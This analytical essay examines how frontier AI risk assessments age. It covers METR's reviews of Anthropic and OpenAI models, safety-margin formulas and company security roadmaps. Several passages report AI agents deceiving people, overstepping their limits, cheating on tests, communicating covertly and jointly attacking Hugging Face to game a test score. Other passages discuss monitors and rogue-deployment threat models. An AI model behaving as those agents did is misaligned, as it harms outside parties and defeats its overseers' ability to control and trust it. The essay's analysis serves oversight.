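METR's March 2026 review concerned Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on that model makes three main claims: that experience with earlier models and Anthropic's training methods give little reason to expect dangerous aims, that tests of the model's behaviour found none, and that the model was not capable enough to undermine those tests. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". But it thought the tests might have been less sensitive than Anthropic believed,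 because the model may have recognised that it was being tested. METR also knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

In May, METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report. Anthropic had drawn on a survey about the use of its models inside the company. METR (2026) objected that the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also disagreed with the threat model, because AI could speed up AI research substantially, and so add to the danger, well before automating it completely.

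METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the lack of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating any key field, suggested that the model was not capable enough.

In both reviews, METR relied partly on evidence that emerged only after release. It wrote in March that it was more confident because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. This is legitimate evidence about the model's risk in March, but Anthropic did not have it when it decided to release the model in February.

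The absence of known problems is better evidence about some harms than others. Many people would notice if a public model suddenly displayed dramatic new abilities, but sabotage inside Anthropic could go unseen. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic overlooked its models' break-ins during tests until events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR tried the company-wide approach in its first Frontier Risk Report, which covers February and March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, including how the companies themselves used those models.

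The threat model was a "rogue deployment", which METR defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR asked whether the agents were able to do serious harm, whether they would attempt it, and whether an attempt could succeed despite the companies' safeguards.

METR assessed agents' ability using six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and the companies' accounts of their own use of them. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary.

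METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations when it assessed motive. It collected real incidents, some of which the companies reported privately, and rated each by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its instructions and what it had done to avoid detection. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

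On opportunity, METR found that the most advanced models needed to reason in words to do hard tasks, so a company that monitored this reasoning would probably notice a plot. The companies' monitoring had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitors and concluded that current models would find them very hard to defeat.

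Putting the three together, METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not hide one of significant scale from an active company investigation or keep it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR also warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

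This finding is more useful than a rating such as "low" because it shows the companies what they have to do. The agents can't hide from an investigation or survive a shutdown, but this protects a company only if someone investigates and the company is willing to treat shutdown as urgent. METR lists a second exercise of this kind for August to October 2026.

### The Hugging Face breach

The breach of Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, less than four months after the period that METR assessed. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

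METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reports that OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in a test of hacking ability and believed they were isolated from each other. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

The breach appears consistent with METR's finding that agents could hide nothing of significant scale, because that finding was about hiding from an active investigation. To contradict it, the agents would have had to stay hidden after OpenAI started looking for them, or keep running despite a serious effort to stop them. The dates suggest they did neither, since OpenAI identified its agents four days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach. METR had also judged it plausible that agents could start something without permission.

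Whether the breach was a rogue deployment is debatable. OpenAI had started the agents, so they had permission to run, but not to communicate with one another or to attack another company. If it counts, it was much larger than the minimal kind that METR had considered plausible in the spring. But the agents may have been more capable by July, and METR's conclusion applied only to those it had assessed. The breach does not clearly confirm METR's warning, because the warning concerned deployments that are harder to find and shut down, and OpenAI traced this one.

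METR's finding about motive held up better. In the spring, it had seen agents overstep their limits to succeed at a task, with no sign of wanting lasting power. When METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face, it similarly concluded that the agents seemed to be acting mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

However, the breach exposed a limit of the finding, which is that an investigation can begin only once someone suspects a problem. The attack lasted three days, and OpenAI discovered who was behind it nine days after it began. METR had not ruled out harm that happens faster than detection. Agents pursuing a test score may do limited damage in nine days, but agents with worse aims could do much more.

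The breach also casts doubt on threat models that cover only deliberate sabotage. Mowshowitz observes that Anthropic's August report focuses on intentional harm, whereas much of the damage at OpenAI was incidental, including corruption of its training process. An assessor who considered only deliberate sabotage could correctly rate that risk as low and still miss an event like this one.

### How a current-risk assessment can mislead

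An assessment can miss a current risk if its scope is too narrow. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors tested and rated its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. When Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February 2026, the gap was still open because the company had not considered these platforms as a source of risk. It has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

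The gap probably did no harm. Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message that people sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from deliberate safety testing, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read all 62 and a random 30 of the safety-testing transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is fairly good evidence that nobody exploited the gap, although its strength depends on how much Sonnet 5 missed.

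More thorough testing of the filters in February would not have found the problem, because the error was in the list of uses, not in the filters. Anthropic now thinks it more likely that it has other similar problems it doesn't know about.

Weak elicitation can make a model seem less capable than it is. In 2024, Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, and one success is enough for an attacker who can recognise a good answer.

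Short tests can also miss behaviours that appear only over time. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), warns of such behaviours when a model has long-term goals, conflicting instructions or repeated interactions. The Hugging Face breach involved this kind of setting, with many agents exchanging messages as they worked. Testing each agent separately on short tasks might not have revealed what they would do together.

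An outside reviewer can check only what the developer shares. METR saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, but ordinary readers had to trust METR's opinion of the redacted passages.

For the August report, Anthropic gave an instance of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review the draft. Mythos 5 wrote that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported. It also criticised Anthropic for withholding the whole account of an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and published the report anyway. Anthropic deserves credit for printing them, but a review by one of the models under assessment is no substitute for an independent one. This review took 24 minutes, and it would be worth little if Mythos 5 had covert capabilities.

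A "low risk" rating can be misread as "safe for the future". In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low. In April, it rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low but higher than for previous models, and said it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. By August, the rating had risen to "low". A minister who relied only on the February report would have been out of date within two months.

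Anthropic says its August assessment of misalignment covers only the risks from present models, including any harm they might do by corrupting later ones. Mowshowitz would like the company to project the risks from future models too, and to explain where it is on pace to handle them. METR warned that more robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible "in the coming months", but a company needs a more precise timeframe to decide when to strengthen its monitoring.

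## Extending a present finding to the months ahead

A company can plan around a warning about "the coming months" if the assessor gives it a date. The assessor examines existing systems, reaches a finding about them, and then says how long readers can rely on it. This approach falls between Shlegeris's two questions. It requires forecasting only how one measured capability will grow over a few months, and readers will soon find out whether the forecast was right.

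The *validity period* of a finding is how long people can rely on it before repeating the assessment. To set it, the assessor needs to know how far the system is below the danger threshold, how fast the gap is closing, and how long the developer would take to respond. Experts often dispute where the threshold is, but the calculation below takes it as given.

### The safety margin

Suppose capability doubles every d months and an assessor measures it every I months. It takes R months to turn the measurements into a report that decision-makers have read, and the developer then needs L months to get a safeguard working.

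The worst case begins with a model that scores just below the level at which the developer would act, so the developer does nothing. The next assessment comes I months later and finds that capability has passed that level. The report arrives after another R months, and the safeguard works L months after that. In the meantime, capability has doubled (I + R + L)/d times. If it is still to be no higher than the danger threshold T, the developer must act when capability C is at most:

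C = T × 2^(-(I + R + L)/d)

The distance between this action level and T is the *safety margin*. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, gives a concrete threshold. A model reaches the framework's cyber tier when it has a 50% chance of solving hacking challenges that take a median human expert eight hours. The table shows how early the developer would have to act.

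| I | R | L | d | Action level as a share of T | Action level if T is 8-hour challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 1/8 | 1 hour |
| 6 | 2 | 4 | 7 | about 0.30 | about 2.4 hours |
| 6 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 1/32 | 15 minutes |
| 3.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 1/4 | 2 hours |

In the third row, the developer has to start work when its model can manage only 15-minute challenges, which few people would find alarming.

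The last row uses a schedule close to METR's own. According to its *Evaluation reports*, METR published evaluations of OpenAI's models in April, August and November 2025, about three and a half months apart, and the November one took about two weeks from first access to publication. With assessments this frequent, the developer can wait to act until capability is twice as high as in the first row. But assessors can shorten only I and R. With a lead time of 12 months and a doubling time of four months, the action level would be one eighth of the threshold even if they measured continuously and reported instantly.

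METR's template would bar a developer from developing a model in the cyber tier until its computer security could stop most malicious attackers from stealing the weights. Suppose that level of security takes a year to put in place. By May 2026, nine months after METR published the template, Mythos Preview was completing all of AISI's hacking tasks of eight hours or more. AISI's tasks differ from the template's, but a developer that began the security work on the day of publication would probably have finished too late.

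Developers seldom publish lead times, but OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests one. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that in mid-August, about a month after the Hugging Face breach, a significant number of workloads were still waiting for more secure environments.

OpenAI chose another way to handle a long lead time when it paused part of its training that summer. A developer that will stop as soon as it reads the report can leave L out of the formula, because its capabilities stop growing while it builds the safeguard. In the first row, this would raise the action level from one eighth of the threshold to one quarter. However, the developer would have to halt work for four months, and may find it hard to keep its promise to stop if rivals continue.

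The formula also gives the validity period of a finding:

V = d × log2(T/C) - R - L

A model that can do one-hour challenges is three doublings below an eight-hour threshold, which is 12 months at a doubling time of four months. Subtracting two months for reporting and four for the safeguard leaves six months before the next measurement is due. For a model at two hours, only two months remain. At three hours the result is negative, so the developer is already late, even though an assessor could truthfully report that the model is well below the threshold.

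### If the doubling time is wrong

Suppose an assessor believes that capability doubles every seven months and sets the action level at 0.30 of the threshold, as in the second row. If the true doubling time is four months, a model just below that level will reach the threshold in just under seven months. The next report will not arrive until month eight, and the safeguard will not work until month 12, when capability is about 2.4 times the threshold. The developer will have had a dangerous model without an adequate safeguard for five months.

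The opposite error is less harmful. If the assessor assumes four months and the actual figure is seven, the model takes 21 months to reach the threshold and the safeguard is ready nine months early. The developer has spent money too soon and may have put up with unnecessary restrictions. For a severe harm, it is therefore usually better to assume faster growth than the central estimate suggests. But an assessor who chooses a cautious value for every assumption will set the action level so low that nearly every model exceeds it, and developers will stop taking it seriously.

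The choice between four and seven months is realistic, because METR had published both as estimates of how fast AI systems were improving at software tasks, four months from recent models and seven from a longer period. Its result for a new OpenAI model in November 2025 was compatible with either estimate. AISI's estimate for hacking fell by a similar proportion that winter, from 8 months to 4.7.

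Long lead times make such errors worse. When 12 months pass between the last reassuring measurement and a working safeguard, replacing a seven-month doubling time with a four-month one lowers the action level by a factor of 2.4. When 20 months pass, the factor is 4.4.

Measurement errors also reduce the margin. If a test understates capability by a factor of two, or a threshold is set twice as high as it should be, the developer loses one doubling time of warning. An assessor who suspects one of these errors should halve the action level.

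### Early-warning tests and triggers

A developer can put the margin into practice with an early-warning test, which is easier than the dangerous task itself. The test measures a skill that a model must have before it can do the dangerous task, with the difficulty set at the action level. For the first row of the table, the test would be a set of one-hour hacking challenges. A model that passes is not yet dangerous, but the developer must start building safeguards.

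A trigger is a condition for running the developer's tests again. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers typically evaluate models during training and both before and after deployment. Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic used two triggers. It would reassess when a model's effective compute (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or when six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated.

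The six-month timer and the fourfold compute trigger each covered a weakness of the other. A model can get much better within weeks if the developer trains it on far more compute, so the timer could go off too late. A model can also improve without a large training run, as people learn to adjust it and give it better tools, and the compute trigger would miss this. But capability does not necessarily rise fourfold when compute does, so an assessor cannot use either trigger to measure how much of the safety margin a new model has used up.

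Anthropic's present rule is based directly on capability and calls for extra analysis of a "significantly" more capable model. However, the company decides what counts as significant, whereas an outsider with access to the training records could have checked whether compute had grown fourfold.

An event can also trigger a reassessment. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has committed under EU rules to reconsider its safety reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise a report sooner if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations with other software increase the risk.

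### METR's finding about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

In its November 2025 evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI's coding model, METR made an unusually explicit attempt to extend a present finding six months ahead.

METR considered two threats. In the first, AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times faster or otherwise cause very rapid progress. In the second, "rogue replication", AI systems acquire the resources they need to run independently of humans, and evade attempts to shut them down. Both could happen before a company releases the model responsible, so METR wanted to know what OpenAI might develop next.

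It began by measuring the model's *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a skilled human would need. The estimate was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. GPT-5, three months older, had scored 2 hours 17 minutes.

METR then projected this forward. It repeatedly resampled its data to get a range of plausible time horizons for the model and growth rates for OpenAI's models. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model 60 days earlier, which would mean its internal models were already further along. METR used the 97.5th percentile of the projections as its worst case, which gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It thought most reasonable ways of doing the calculation would give less than 20 hours.

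Finally, METR considered whether a model with a 20-hour horizon could carry out either threat, and thought it could not. To make researchers ten times faster, AI would have to do nearly all the engineering with little supervision, because checking code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it. METR also observed that agents did worse in practice than on its tests. They could solve hour-long coding problems and still make catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR concluded that, if the trend held, the risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's agents over the next six months was very low.

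The six-month limit was an improvement on METR's evaluation of GPT-5. There, METR said further "incremental" development was unlikely to be dangerous, and defined incremental as a gain no larger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. This was nearly circular, because it amounted to saying small improvements would have small effects. It also gave readers no idea when a larger improvement might come. METR acknowledged the problem and switched to calendar time.

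The finding still depended heavily on OpenAI's assurances. The company told METR that it had not suppressed the model's capabilities, that it knew of no evidence against the results, and that the assumptions behind the 20-hour bound were reasonable. METR received confidential information about those assumptions but did not independently verify the assurances. METR also said it could not rule out a break in the trend, such as one caused by a new algorithm or an unusually large increase in compute.

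The margin below METR's 20-hour bound was smaller than the central estimate suggests. That estimate counted cheating as failure and included some faulty tasks. When METR counted successful cheating as success and left out the faulty tasks, the estimate rose to 5 hours 15 minutes, and the upper end of its range rose to 17.4 hours. METR called this "far from concerning", and counting cheating as success probably does overstate what a model can do. But 17.4 hours is close to the bound even before any further growth.

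METR also did not ask how long OpenAI would need to prepare. If the danger threshold were 20 hours, which is stricter than METR's own view, the model was just under three doublings away on the central estimate. That would take about 12 months at the faster growth rate and about 20 at the slower. OpenAI could accept that the next six months were safe and still need to start immediately on any safeguard that takes a year.

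### Forward estimates under the EU Code

Companies that sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commit to making their own forecasts. Each company defines tiers for its systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm such as AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each risk, it estimates when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and draw on surveys or forecasts made with other companies. It must state its assumptions and uncertainties.

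The company must also describe, in general terms, the safeguards that each tier would need. An assessor could use this description alongside the company's estimate of when it will reach each tier. If the company expects to reach the next tier in 10 to 18 months and the required security takes a year to build, the work may already be late. But the provision on forward estimates does not require the company to state this lead time, so the assessor would have to find it out separately. The company must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of the whole framework, so the office can ask about the lead time.

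Signatories to the code must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, taking into account how they expect to develop and use their models over the next 12. If capability doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, and a forecast made at the start could be badly out of date by the end. To help prevent this, the code calls for earlier reviews after serious incidents or material changes in a model's capabilities. It also calls for quick tests at trigger points throughout a model's life, which companies can define by time, compute, stage of development or what the model has access to.

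These estimates come from the companies that would have to pay for the safeguards, and a company that predicts a later date can justify starting work on them later. Because companies must state their assumptions, the AI Office can check them, and after a few years it can also compare the predicted dates with the actual ones.

### Safety cases before training continues

Even a short validity period may be too long for a model in training, because the model can change substantially between scheduled assessments. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try tasks and rewarding success.

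OpenAI wrote that this documentation would ideally be a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI wants to apply the idea before deployment, to the next stretch of training. It called full safety cases an aspiration because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes AI harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

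The guidelines ask for evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express, they say, among other things, that developers should avoid rewarding models for cheating, track how often models recognise tests, and set a level at which this recognition blocks further training. Developers should also attack their own sandboxes using saved versions of the model in training. The sandbox test is a good way to extend a finding, since a sandbox that held an earlier model may not hold its replacement.

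According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers would review each safety case under OpenAI's proposed principles, and any one of them could veto the run. Training would also pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. A safety case can therefore lapse during the run, before its review date.

By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from one stage to the next. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, had written that the September proposal might not be enough but would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI fully implemented it. Much depends on the reviewers, and all those named in the guidelines work for the company. Some are responsible for the training they would have to stop. The guidelines also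 cover only reinforcement learning, so a case for continuing a run does not show that the resulting model is safe for employees or the public to use.

### Tests that reach their ceiling

An assessor cannot project a capability that the tests no longer measure. In November 2025, METR estimated the longest time horizon its tasks could measure by imagining an agent that matched the best result so far on each task. This agent's time horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. If METR's worst case for April 2026 had come true, METR might have struggled to confirm it.

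METR ran into this difficulty within months. It estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of "at least 16 hours", and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The estimate is not directly comparable with the November projection, which was for OpenAI's models and was made before METR revised its tasks in January, so it does not show that the projection failed. But METR had based its reassurance on a bound of 20 hours, and it could no longer tell from its tests whether a model was above or below that bound.

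The ceiling makes it impossible to calculate a validity period. A model that scores "at least 16 hours" might have a horizon of 16 hours or 40, a difference of more than five months of progress if the doubling time is four months. The assessor also can't update the doubling time, because later models will score "at least 16 hours" too, even if progress has sped up.

A ceiling does less harm to an early-warning test, as long as it is above the action level. Once a model solves every challenge in a one-hour set, for example, the developer knows that it must act. But the developer will also need harder tests to find out how much time is left, and those take time to prepare. METR had very few tasks longer than 20 hours in November, and some of the examples it gave were hypothetical.

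OpenAI has proposed a measure that doesn't depend on a supply of hard tasks. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes a plan by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base shared limits on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is lower when predictions are better. On OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Pachocki reports that major new abilities in hacking and mathematics appeared below 0.8, and he expects more between 0.68 and 0.7. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes using perplexity alongside other evaluations and requiring developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each threshold.

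Perplexity could work as a trigger for reassessment, since developers can measure it during training, but it is a poor substitute for a test of a particular threat. Pachocki concedes that perplexity does not correspond directly to tasks, and that step-by-step reasoning makes models more capable without lowering their perplexity. A model could therefore cross a danger threshold while its perplexity stayed the same.

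### New uses and missing threats

A finding can also become outdated early because people start using the model differently. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that failed, once staff began using it, in ways the existing pre-deployment tests had not captured. The model's persistence gave it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and began monitoring whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access.

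No estimate of the doubling time would have predicted this, because the problem came from a new use rather than steady growth on an old test. An assessor can partly guard against it by attaching conditions to the date. For example, METR's finding about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max assumed that OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety work or let it perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. If OpenAI had changed either practice in January, the finding would have needed review then, even with four months of its validity period left.

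Conditions don't help with a threat that the assessor did not assess. METR explicitly excluded misuse, including hacking by criminals, from its evaluation. OpenAI first treated one of its models as High in cybersecurity on 5 February 2026, 11 weeks into the six months that METR's finding covered. The two judgements are consistent, but a minister who remembered only that METR had found the risk "very low" for six months could have missed the change.

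The Hugging Face breach came in July, two months after METR's six-month period ended. METR's finding would have given no warning of it even if the same measurements had been projected further ahead, because METR had not set a danger threshold for what the agents did. They broke out of a test and attacked another company, without speeding up AI research tenfold or setting themselves up to run independently.

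## Assessing whether a developer is on track

In November 2025, METR reported how long readers could rely on its measurements of OpenAI's model, but not whether OpenAI was building what it would need after that. To find that out, an assessor starts with a capability that no system has yet, works out which safeguards it would require, and compares the time needed to build them with the time available.

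### The procedure, with an invented case

The assessor begins by naming the future capability and the threat it would create. For example, a developer's later models might be able to break into hospital networks without human help, and criminals might want to steal such a model to hold hospitals to ransom. "Much more powerful AI" is too vague, because nobody can say what would protect against it.

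The safeguards a developer needs depend on the threat. Here the developer needs security that stops organised criminals from copying the weights. An assessor worried about the developer's own customers would look for filters and identity checks. The developer might be ahead on those but behind on security.

Next, the assessor estimates when the capability will arrive, either from the doubling time and the danger threshold or from the developer's own forecast. Suppose the estimate is 18 months from now.

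The assessor then measures progress. The developer has divided its security programme into 12 equal milestones and finished four of them in the past 12 months. At that rate the other eight will take 24 months, so the programme will be six months late.

If the developer did the easy milestones first, the rest will take longer than the calculated 24 months. Some work also has to happen in a fixed order, such as building a guarded data centre before moving the weights into it, and hiring more people may not speed it up much. The assessor should therefore ask which chain of dependent tasks will take longest. The assessor should also test whether the measures marked as finished work, for example by hiring a hacker to try to reach the weights after the developer reports restricting access to them.

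One way for the developer to close the gap is to finish eight milestones in 18 months, which is a third faster than its current pace. If it continues at its current pace for another six months, it will then have to work 50% faster than that pace to catch up. After a year, it will have to work twice as fast.

The developer can delay the model by six months. To guard against theft, it would have to postpone the training that produces the capability, because thieves can steal a model as soon as the weights exist. Postponing only the public release would be enough to guard against misuse by customers, but not against theft.

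Alternatively, the developer can restrict the model's use. When the capability arrives, it will have finished 10 of the 12 milestones. If the remaining two concern the rented data centres from which it serves customers, it can keep the model in its own better-protected building until it finishes them. It would lose sales for six months but could still use the model for research. If the remaining milestones concern employees whom criminals might bribe, moving the model would not help.

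All of these cost money, so the assessor has to judge whether the developer would pay. Some evidence comes from the developer's budgets and staffing, the exceptions in its safety policy, and what it did the last time an unfinished safeguard threatened a launch date. A developer is not on track if it would drop its plan, however good, as soon as a rival pulled ahead. This is probably the hardest judgement in the procedure, because the company's leaders may not know themselves what they would do.

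Finally, the assessor states the gap and the assumptions behind it: "If models can break into hospital networks unaided in 18 months, this developer's protection against organised criminals will be six months late at its present pace. The developer has not said whether it would withhold the model." Readers who expect the capability to arrive at a different date can then recalculate the gap.

### Protecting model weights from states

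Stein-Perlman made an argument of this form about a much harder threat in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. He was considering AI that greatly accelerates AI research. If others can steal such a model immediately, he argued, its developer cannot spend much time on safety without being overtaken. A developer with a secure lead could more plausibly put safety first.

Stein-Perlman described how much security this would take using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. The scale runs from SL1 to SL5 according to which attackers a company can keep out. Roughly, SL3 means keeping out organised criminals, SL4 means keeping out the routine operations of states with strong hacking programmes, and SL5 means keeping out the same states when stealing the model is a top priority. He thought SL3 was appropriate for the models of 2025, because criminals might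 steal the weights and spread them widely. He thought developers would need SL5 for models that greatly accelerate research.

He then compared this with what four companies had and what they planned:

| Company | Security in 2025, as Stein-Perlman judged it | Plan for later models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Adequate if its claim to stop organised criminals is true, but the claim leaves out many insiders | Protection against states by the time AI dramatically accelerates AI progress, with little detail |
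| OpenAI | Probably slightly above SL2 | Write a higher standard later |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 | SL4, once AI can fully automate AI research at a competitive cost |
| xAI | Claims to stop motivated non-state attackers, which he found very implausible | None stated |

The dispute about insiders shows how much can depend on a definition. In May 2025, shortly before Anthropic had to meet its own standard, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers the standard covered. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company reasoned that mass misuse was more likely to come from a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's filters, than from theft, and that few employees would be capable of theft. Stein-Perlman objected that outsiders can hack an employee, so a company vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable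 to many outsiders. Anthropic's reasoning does not address how many employees might be hacked.

Stein-Perlman also expected the companies to abandon their plans for strong security because it is expensive. Their policies allowed for this. Google DeepMind described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did. Anthropic's policy let it lower its required safeguards if a rival reached the same capability without equivalent protection.

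He did not think that even a safety-focused company should build SL5 alone, partly because less careful rivals would force it to rush. If SL5 was too costly, he wanted companies to have clearly better security than their rivals and be ready to prove it, to say publicly that the situation was bad, and to seek an agreement that would let everyone afford stronger security. So when he judged that companies were not on track, he was partly criticizing the race between them.

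Stein-Perlman's argument gave neither an arrival date nor a lead time for SL5, so readers could tell that the companies were behind but not by how much.

Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the company's safety policy, later defended the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He wrote that Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable probability of reaching, within two years, the capabilities for which the old policy implied a need for protection against state-backed attackers. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. He also quoted RAND's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Karnofsky opposes a unilateral pause, but he agrees with Stein-Perlman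 that Anthropic was not on track to keep states out.

In 2025, Anthropic was the only one of the four companies to say it wanted to protect its weights from states. It no longer promises to do so on its own. Since February 2026, it has recommended that the whole industry reach roughly SL4 by the time AI can automate research, but has committed itself only to projects exploring such security. SL4 is less than Stein-Perlman asked for. Anthropic would base the exact requirement on the strongest attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime, so the security a developer needs would depend partly on diplomacy.

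Anthropic has begun to build some of the necessary technology, as its Roadmap records, but this is still a prototype and doesn't yet protect any model weights. The only company that had promised to keep state attackers out has since withdrawn that promise, so Stein-Perlman's verdict looks stronger now than when he wrote it.

### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

The Roadmap (Anthropic, 2026) is one of the few public documents that let an outsider check a developer's safety plans against dates. Anthropic describes the goals in it as ambitious but achievable. The company publishes a redacted version, logs changes, and grades its own progress. The table shows the eight original goals from February 2026 and their status in the October edition.

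| Goal | Original target | Status on 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start one to three ambitious security research projects | 1 April 2026 | Met, with two projects |
| Report on how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Met on 29 March, with no follow-up goal |
| Publish proposals for policymakers | 1 July 2026 | Met by 8 July, in Anthropic's view |
| Keep the training of its models in line with its published principles | 1 October 2026 | Retired after partial completion |
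| Get better than outside hackers at defeating its own filters | 1 January 2027 | Met on 6 October |
| Automate investigations of attacks | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Move toward monitoring all internal AI development | 1 January 2027 | Open |
| Strengthen security across the company | 1 July 2027 | Open, with data centre and platform security added |

Anthropic met four of the eight, but these are not equally informative. Starting a project or writing a report is easy to verify but does little by itself to reduce risk.

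The goal about filters was harder, and Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence in reaching it. The company already paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and wanted an internal method that was at least as good. It tested an automated system on eight questions that the outsiders had also attempted, against three generations of its biological-weapons filters. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations of question and filter generation, and tied in the other. The system took one to two days, while the outsiders took weeks to months.

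This is a strong result on a test that Anthropic had described in advance, although the reported comparison left out chemical weapons, which the original goal had covered. It shows that Anthropic can find weaknesses faster, but the company still has to fix them. An attacker who built a similar system might find the same weaknesses just as fast.

Anthropic's retired goal concerned its Constitution, which describes how it wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic kept the Constitution public and up to date and measured how well its models followed it. But it tested its arguments for the models' alignment less extensively than it had intended. It also stopped routinely running a planned check of its training data, because the check found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The check may have been redundant or bad at finding problems, and Anthropic could tell which by planting known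 violations in the data.

Anthropic says it is reconsidering which alignment goals would be most effective. Until it decides, the Roadmap has no dated goal for alignment, although Anthropic's policy says the Roadmap will contain concrete alignment plans. An assessor can still examine Anthropic's alignment work but cannot use the Roadmap to judge whether that work is late.

The two security projects give some evidence about lead times. In one, Anthropic tried out its main research workflows under extreme security, including isolated networks. In April, it set a deadline of 15 May for listing the necessary components and estimating costs and timelines. Ten days before the deadline, it moved the date to 30 September so that staff could work on its broader security goal. A job planned for six weeks took six months. Anthropic may have made the right choice, but an assessor who had relied on the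 original date would have been more than four months off.

In May, Anthropic (2026) also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some finished models in isolated environments soon, though it had prioritized other work over the corresponding physical security. The public log does not include estimates of the lost productivity or the time a full version would take, which an assessor most needs.

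The second project produced a working prototype that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. This could reveal that an intruder had secretly replaced or altered a model, but it does not prevent anyone from stealing one.

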